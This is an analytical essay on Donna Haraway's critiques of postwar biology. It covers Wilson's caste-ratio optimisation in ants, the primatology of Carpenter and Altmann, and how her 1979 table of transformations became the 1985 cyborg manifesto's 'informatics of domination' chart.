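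Much of her argument depends on the word "control", which has two meanings. In cybernetics, a system controls itself when it corrects its own errors, and no part of it has to be in charge. In an army or a firm, control usually means that some people direct others. Haraway moves from the first meaning to the second without showing that Wilson did. Hölldobler and Wilson describe experiments that illustrate the first meaning in chapter 9 of *The Ants* (1990). Hungry fire ant foragers collected more honey, which adult workers eat. Foragers that were full brought back more vegetable oil and egg yolk when the nurses or larvae were hungry. The colony corrected its diet although no ant gave orders. Chapter 7 of *The Ants* estimates that a typical colony uses only 10 to 20 kinds of signal.

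Haraway could reply that postwar managers also came to prefer well-designed systems to shouting foremen, and that the lack of shouting does not make workers freer. But an ant colony, unlike a firm, has no owners who choose what the system is for, so a biologist who describes its feedback is not necessarily describing domination.

### How many soldiers should a colony have?

Wilson borrowed most directly in his ergonomics of castes. He took the term ergonomics from industrial research, and Haraway's notes identify the textbook he cited. In many ant species the workers come in distinct sizes, called castes, such as large soldiers and small foragers. Wilson compared the colony to "a factory constructed inside a fortress". Its products are the young queens and males that fly off to found new colonies, and the best mix of castes lets a full-grown colony produce them fastest.

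In 1968 Wilson treated the mix of castes as a problem in linear programming, a method for meeting several requirements with the fewest resources. In an invented example, a colony needs 100 units of defence and 110 of foraging. A soldier supplies 5 units of defence and 1 of foraging, while a small worker supplies 1 of defence and 2 of foraging. Raising a small worker takes 1 unit of food, and raising a soldier takes 3. A colony with no soldiers needs 100 small workers, which take 100 units of food. A colony with 10 soldiers and 50 small workers meets both requirements exactly with 80 units, which leaves more food for raising queens and males. If soldiers became twice as good at defence, about 5 of them and 53 small workers would meet the same requirements. The theory therefore predicts, slightly surprisingly, that a caste should become rarer as it becomes better at its job.

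Haraway explained that optimisation means finding a compromise, a mix that is good enough under the given constraints, and that an optimal colony may contain plenty of idle ants. She therefore rejected any comparison with the older scientific management of Frederick Taylor, who tried to get the most out of each worker. She still thought it would be hard to find a clearer case of biology done with sciences "rooted in military combat, competitive sexuality, and capitalist production".

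Linear programming does have a military root, since George Dantzig developed it for the US Air Force in 1947. But Leonid Kantorovich had worked out much the same method in Leningrad in 1939, after a Soviet plywood trust asked him how to share work among its machines. Socialist planners also need to get the most from limited materials. This history supports Haraway's claim that the tool came from administrators, but "capitalist" seems the wrong name for it.

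The two most useful tests of the caste predictions that Haraway found "disquieting" came after her essay, and their results are mixed.

In *A Test of Optimal Caste Ratio Theory Using the Ant Camponotus (Colobopsis)* (1986), Walker and Stamps counted the castes in wild colonies of an ant whose soldiers guard the nest while smaller workers forage. As George Oster and Wilson had predicted, a graph of soldiers against workers curved one way in the breeding season and the other way outside it, and colonies had more soldiers per worker in the breeding season. However, colonies with more soldiers produced more winged queens and males, which suggests that the population had not reached the optimum. The ants did not adjust their castes to differences in food, competitors or predators between years or places. When Walker and Stamps removed soldiers in the laboratory, colonies were slow to restore the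 balance because they kept raising new soldiers and workers in the same low ratio.

Hasegawa (1997), in *The Optimal Caste Ratio in Polymorphic Ants*, got a better fit with a related Japanese species. He measured how well each caste performed each task and multiplied the efficiencies together to score every possible mix of castes. The best-scoring mix closely matched wild colonies. The match held when he included all the jobs that the large workers do, which leaves some room for suspicion, since a modeller can keep adding jobs until the model fits. More convincingly, when he changed the caste proportions in live colonies, their production of young changed as the model predicted.

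Hasegawa found that, at least in his species, changing the mix of castes changes how many young a colony raises. If the predictions had failed, Haraway could have said that biologists had imposed the model of a factory on the ants, but this result makes that hard to maintain. Her claim about where the method came from holds whether or not the predictions succeed, because, as she accepted, a borrowed method can give right answers. She cannot, however, use the borrowing as evidence that the description is distorted. Walker and Stamps removed soldiers, counted their replacements, and found a distortion in the assumption that colonies can adjust their castes freely. Part of what the optimisers had left out was physiology, the science that Haraway said they had pushed into second place.

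Hasegawa also concluded that selection among colonies had adjusted the ratio. Haraway had written in 1979 that sociobiologists no longer had any use for the colony as a superorganism, a group that evolves and functions like a single body. Wilson later changed his emphasis, and in 2009 he and Hölldobler published a book on insect societies called *The Superorganism*.

### From Carpenter to Altmann

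Haraway's primate story begins in Yerkes's laboratory. C. R. Carpenter (1905–1975) had written his doctoral thesis on how removing pigeons' sex glands affects their behaviour. In 1931 he went to work for Yerkes, who wanted someone to observe wild primates after two disappointing expeditions. According to the encyclopedia article *Carpenter, Clarence Ray*, he spent nearly eight months between 1931 and 1933 watching howler monkeys on Barro Colorado, an island in the Panama Canal Zone. To make sense of a group's social life, he described each possible kind of pair in turn, such as male with female or female with young. In Thailand in 1937 he recorded gibbon calls and played them back to learn what the calls did.

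Carpenter then helped set up a colony of about 400 rhesus monkeys, shipped from India to the island of Cayo Santiago off Puerto Rico, for field research and to supply medical laboratories. There he removed the dominant male from a group and watched how the rest regained their stability. Physiologists experiment this way, removing a part to learn what it did, and Carpenter had done much the same with the pigeons.

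Haraway read the removal as a sign of Carpenter's concern with social control, a preoccupation of American society at the time. Montgomery (2005), in *Place, Practice and Primatology*, offers a more practical explanation. Many biologists regarded fieldwork as anecdotal, and Carpenter intervened more and more as he tried to bring it up to laboratory standards. He had also come to find ordinary fieldwork inefficient, since an observer might wait years for a dominant male to die. Montgomery's account explains why Carpenter's method changed. Haraway's explains why he kept asking the same question, since he had already written about calls as a means of social control while he was still taking care not to disturb the howlers.

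The full subtitle of Haraway's 1983 study, "from a physiology to a cybernetics of primate society", places the whole transition within Carpenter's career. According to a note in her 1991 book, Carpenter later worked on educational television and applied to it the same hierarchical idea of organisation that he had used for monkeys in the 1940s. This reverses the usual direction of her argument, because he took ideas from primate research and applied them to communications. Primate research colonies also existed outside the United States. *Primate Colonies and the Extraction of Value*, an extract from *Primate Visions* published by Verso Books, mentions the permanent primate station that the Soviet Union opened at Sukhumi in 1924.

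Stuart Altmann, one of Wilson's graduate students at Harvard, took the statistical approach much further. He watched the Cayo Santiago monkeys in the late 1950s, listed their social acts, and counted how often each one followed each of the others. He published the analysis in 1965 as "Sociobiology of Rhesus Monkeys", ten years before Wilson's book. In a made-up example, if a monkey is equally likely to do any of four things next, an observer's uncertainty is 2 bits. If after a threat it flees half the time, grimaces a quarter of the time, and threatens back a quarter of the time, the uncertainty is 1.5 bits, so knowing about the threat removes half a bit.

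In this method, a signal is anything that changes the odds of what another animal does next. Altmann did not need Yerkes's drives or personalities, and he could leave open what a monkey meant by a grimace. This is the best primate example of the change Haraway described. Other students of animal communication recognised a limitation of the method. A survey of monkeys in *How Animals Communicate* (1977) pointed out that a signal's meaning depends on the situation and on the history of the animals involved. Understanding a group therefore takes very long studies, which existed for only a few species. Pooling the odds across a colony loses this history, because it counts threats from old allies and from strangers together.

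Wilson wanted a general science of such signals and took its name, zoosemiotics, from the linguist Thomas Sebeok. In *Zoosemiotic Components of Human Communication*, Sebeok recalls introducing the word in 1963 for the overlap between the science of signs and the study of animal behaviour. Some of what he says would support Haraway's argument. He proposed, half seriously, a field called endosemiotics for the "cybernetic systems within the body", and he followed the biologist François Jacob in describing a single series of communicating systems from cells to coalitions of nations. Yet he also argued that animal sounds often cannot be paraphrased in words, and that zoosemiotics had so far failed to shed light on the origin of language. Haraway held that the communications sciences as a whole aimed to make every message translatable into every other code, and Sebeok doubted that this was possible.

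### The primatologists' reply

Most primatologists who reviewed *Primate Visions* disliked it. Several complained about the writing, which Alison Jolly called "armor-plated, post-modern, feminist jargon". Others thought Haraway was attacking their authority by treating science as a form of storytelling. She had said in the book that she did not mean to be hostile. Feminist scholars mostly admired the book and came away with a rather favourable view of primatology.

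The most important objection to Haraway's history came from Robin Dunbar, Peter Rodman and Meredith Small, who reviewed the book in 1990. They had worked in the field and did not recognise her account of it. Their testimony is evidence because Haraway was making claims about what they and their colleagues had been trying to do, although participants can be wrong about why their discipline changed, and few scientists keep track of who funded their teachers' equipment. Wilson's memory of Lorenz's lecture is the same kind of evidence. Relations between Haraway and primatologists later improved, and *Primate Encounters* (2000), a collection on how ideas about primate society had changed, includes a chapter by her alongside theirs.

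## From the 1979 table to the "informatics of domination"

In April 1983, the year her study of Carpenter came out, Haraway gave a talk at Barnard College on the "political dilemmas of a cyborg feminist". A cyborg is a hybrid of organism and machine. The talk grew into "A Manifesto for Cyborgs", which *Socialist Review* published in 1985. The manifesto includes a two-column chart. In a note to the 1991 reprint, Haraway identifies the first table of "The Biological Enterprise" as an earlier version of this chart and says that the differences "indicate shifts in argument".

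### The two tables

The 1979 table sets out 17 pairs of terms under the heading "Transformations in Life Science in the Twentieth Century". Yerkes represents the column before the Second World War and Wilson the column after it. The 1985 chart has 32 pairs, which run from what Haraway calls "comfortable old hierarchical dominations" to "scary new networks". Its last pair sets "White Capitalist Patriarchy" against "Informatics of Domination", her name for a world order that exercises power through information systems. Six pairs in the first table have a near counterpart in the second:

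| 1979: before the war | 1979: after the war | 1985: old | 1985: new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | Cybernetic machine | Organism | Biotic component |
| Physiology | Systems theory | Physiology | Communications engineering |
| Time-motion studies | Ergonomics | Organic division of labour | Ergonomics / cybernetics of labour |
| Adaptivity | Optimisation | Perfection | Optimisation |
| Eugenics for race hygiene | Sexual investment strategies for genetic profit | Eugenics | Population control |
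| Intelligence | Information | Mind | Artificial intelligence |

The fourth row hardly changes, since Haraway had already written in 1979 that Yerkes looked for perfection in adaptivity. The first row changes more than it seems to, because a cybernetic machine is still a whole that regulates itself, whereas a biotic component is a part that somebody could fit into a larger system. In the fifth row, a biological theory about mating gives way to a policy that governments apply to women. The entries in the last row correspond least closely.

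Setting terms in opposite columns exaggerates the break between them. The 1979 table puts "homoeostasis" before the war and "feedback" after it, but Wiener developed his ideas with Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist who had worked with Walter Cannon, who coined the word "homeostasis". Feedback was the engineers' account of how a body maintains the stability Cannon had described, so on this point cybernetics continued physiology more than it replaced it. The 1985 chart omits the pair.

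The 1979 table was about biology, though two of its rows concerned managing workers and one concerned eugenics. The 1985 chart covers much more. The realist novel gives way to science fiction, and Freud to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. The family wage, which a man earned to support a household, gives way to comparable worth, the demand that employers pay as much for women's jobs as for men's jobs of similar skill. A racial ranking of peoples gives way to "Neo-imperialism, United Nations humanism". The war was the line between the columns in 1979, but in 1985 "Second World War" is an entry in the old column, opposite "Star Wars", the nickname of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

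This makes the later chart harder to test. A historian can check a row of the 1979 table against what Yerkes and Wilson wrote, but it is much less clear what evidence would count against "Heat / Noise" or "Freud / Lacan", or why changes in psychoanalysis and in factory work should belong to one transition.

Haraway does offer economic evidence in the text around the chart. She takes Richard Gordon's idea of a "homework economy", in which jobs of all kinds acquire the insecurity, irregular hours and low status of jobs that employers used to give only to women. She points to the women who assembled electronics in Asia and Silicon Valley, and to unionised men in rich countries who were losing their jobs for good. She says new technology made this reorganisation possible but did not cause it.

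In 1979 Haraway asked how the economy had shaped biology. In 1985 she mostly asked how the communications sciences and biotechnology were helping to reorganise work and daily life. Evidence about electronics factories is directly relevant to the later question but does not help settle the earlier one.

### Control by rates and codes

In its general account of control, the manifesto applies the 1979 analysis to society at large. Haraway expects those in power to pay less attention to the integrity of a person or thing and more to "rates of flow across boundaries". In the case of childbirth, an older authority might have told a woman that motherhood was her nature, while a newer planner sets a target for the birth rate and treats her as an individual decision-maker with goals and costs. This method closely fits the social aim Haraway attributed to the new biology in 1979, which was statistical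 control of the mass through communications systems.

Haraway writes that any component can connect with any other once someone has constructed "the proper standard, the proper code". In her examples of telephone technology, computer design, weapons deployment and databases, engineers work out how fast, in what direction and with what probability information flows. She argues that modern biologists do the same when they treat an organism as a problem of genetic coding, and that both groups are searching for "a common language in which all resistance to instrumental control disappears".

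Haraway goes too far when she says that information allows "universal translation, and so unhindered instrumental power", because such power does not follow from translation. Wilson could compare a fire ant's trail with a bee's dance in bits without gaining any power over either insect. A telephone standard connects union organisers as readily as managers. A shared code makes some kinds of control easier, but who uses the code depends on who owns the equipment and who may connect to it. Haraway partly concedes this when she insists that she is describing structured relations among people, not technology acting by itself.

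Stress also carries over from the earlier essay. According to the caption to the 1979 table, the newer biology appeals to the relief of stress and other signs of human obsolescence. By 1985 stress has become the typical illness of every kind of component, and Haraway defines it as "communications breakdown". If a person, a firm and an immune system are all communications systems, then whatever goes wrong with any of them is a failure of communication. This matters politically because a manager who thinks of an exhausted worker as an overloaded channel may offer stress management when the worker needs shorter hours. But the example has the same historical problem as homeostasis, since stress originated in the physiology of the old column. The research that made it a medical idea began in the 1930s, when the endocrinologist Hans Selye studied the glands of injured rats.

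### Feminists and the authority of science

Haraway ended the 1979 essay by calling for a socialist-feminist science while admitting that she did not know what it would be like. "In the Beginning Was the Word", published two years later, looks at feminists who had started to write one. Haraway borrowed a comparison from the literary critics Sandra Gilbert and Susan Gubar, who had argued that nineteenth-century women writers, brought up on Milton's version of Adam and Eve, either retold the story to get it right or proclaimed a new one. Haraway thought feminist biologists could likewise either clean up bad research on hormones and brains or announce a different science.

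Either way they would be claiming authority, and she had just criticised how Barash claimed his. She thought the open sexism of his book mattered less than his picture of the scientist as the expert who can read the genes' code and therefore tell people what they really want. In 1979 she had treated that code mainly as economics and engineering, but now she was asking who gets to interpret it.

Haraway reads most closely an essay by Ruth Hubbard, who had signed the Boston letter against Wilson. Hubbard argued that language helps to generate reality, and that science had become the most respectable way of making new realities official. Later in the essay, Hubbard stated as fact that humans and apes diverged some fifteen million years ago, and that upright posture, smaller teeth and larger brains were the main changes since. "Maybe", Haraway replied, but she asked what rules made this part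 of the story readable when the behaviour of early humans was not. She suspected that people had merely stopped arguing about posture, and pointed out that both posture and the date had been bitterly disputed before.

The date was a good choice, because most estimates now put the split between humans and chimpanzees at well under ten million years ago, so Hubbard's sentence was less secure than it looked. But scientists revised the date because of evidence from proteins, DNA and fossils, and they didn't need to change their politics to accept it. The revision supports Haraway's warning that a fact may be only a truce. It also supports Hubbard's practice of reporting the best current evidence, which a scientist has to do even if she believes that all facts depend on theory.

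Haraway wrote that a theory of knowledge that excuses people from taking a stand on how things are is "of little use to women trying to build a shared politics". The philosophers Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding drew an alternative from Marx, arguing that oppressed people have no interest in passing off appearances as reality and so are better placed to see how things work. Haraway called this promising but not fully convincing, and put off the argument. The essay closes with the editors' call, in *Women Look at Biology Looking at Women*, for a renewed unity of humankind with nature. Haraway grants that this is a feminist voice, then asks whether it is "also a humanist whisper". She used humanism to mean the project of discovering a true human self, which she thought Barash and the feminists shared.

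### Continuity or reversal

In 1979 Haraway wrote that "only material struggle can end the logic of domination", though she granted that the computer was more than a product of war and the control of labour. In 1985 she described cyborgs as the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, "not to mention state socialism", and observed that such offspring "are often exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". The mention of state socialism is a small correction that allows for methods like Kantorovich's, which came out of Soviet planning.

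The manifesto can look like a reversal. Haraway had used the machine as her picture of what was wrong with biology, but now she argued for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries" between machine and organism. She criticised American socialists and feminists for resisting technology in the name of an imagined organic body. "We cannot go back ideologically or materially", she wrote. She had once called sociobiology the science of capitalist reproduction, but in the manifesto she presented biological determinism as only one of several positions on the kinship of humans and animals, which she welcomed.

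There is about as much evidence for continuity. Haraway had never recommended going back to the organism, since Yerkes's biology of organisms was also a science of management. The remark about the computer already allows that a tool may outgrow its funders' purposes, and Marx had said much the same about capitalist industry. She also remained afraid of the machines. The manifesto calls modern war "a cyborg orgy" and warns of a final grid of control over the planet. She asks readers to consider both this danger and the cyborg's promise together, because each perspective shows things that can't be seen from the other.

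Her attitude to technology therefore changed less than her attitude to human nature. In 1979 she still hoped that a society of abundance would permit "the full discovery" of human nature, although she was already calling Wilson's humanism the core of his sexism. By 1985 she had given up that hope but was still suspicious of humanism. Her cyborg has no original unity to recover, and she lists "unalienated labour", the classic Marxist goal, among the temptations it does without. The question she put to the feminist editors in 1981 comes between these two positions.

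Haraway also had reasons outside biology for the change. She relied heavily on Chela Sandoval, who had argued that a Black woman or a Chicana in the United States could not speak simply as a woman, because in practice that meant a white woman, or simply as a Black person or a Chicano, because that meant a man. "Women of colour" were joined by a deliberate coalition rather than a shared essence. Haraway accepted that white socialist feminists, herself included, had kept an "embarrassed silence about race" while looking for a single ground of domination. This partly repairs the neglect of race in her account of Yerkes and explains why she no longer expected one oppressed group to provide the true view of nature.

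Haraway's suggestion that cyborgs may be unfaithful is still more of a hope than a finding. Her main example is the Livermore Action Group, which brought together engineers, witches, Christians and Leninists to oppose a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. The group was an unlikely coalition, but it is not an example of a military technology turned against its makers. Hutchinson's systems ecology, which she had praised in 1979, would have been a better example.

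### The chart in 2025

In Duke University Press's *Informatics of Domination* (2025), edited by Zach Blas, Melody Jue and Jennifer Rhee, fifty scholars, artists and writers take up the chart one line at a time. The introduction takes its title, "Chart of Transitions", from the sentence in which Haraway first presents the chart. The publisher traces the chart to the 1985 essay, though Haraway traces it back to 1979 in her own note. She also contributed a short afterword, "Pandemics of Transformation for Livable Worlds".

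Seven of the 38 chapters return to the line on white capitalist patriarchy. Eighteen add a third term to their pair, as if Haraway's new column were now out of date too. Rita Raley adds "Generation" to "Representation / Simulation", and Tung-Hui Hu adds "War as Big Data" after the Second World War and Star Wars. The 1985 chart already paired "Mind" with artificial intelligence. Ana Teixeira Pinto writes on that line, and Lucy Suchman writes on "Labor / Robotics". The collection also includes conversations with an AI trained on Black oral history.

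*Epilogue* (Reed, 2025) presents a series of diagrams about the "unspecified 'info'" in Haraway's phrase "informatics of domination". The 1979 table listed "information" opposite "intelligence", but the word is missing from the 1985 pairs. Reed points out that people who use identical mathematics interpret information in conflicting ways. One interpretation ties it more to novelty than to predictability, so that it is no longer simply the opposite of noise. Shannon's measure allows this, since a message the receiver could have predicted carries no information and a completely random one carries the most. Counting in bits therefore doesn't commit a biologist to valuing either order or surprise, but Haraway's account of information as an instrument of control assumes that the choice has been made.
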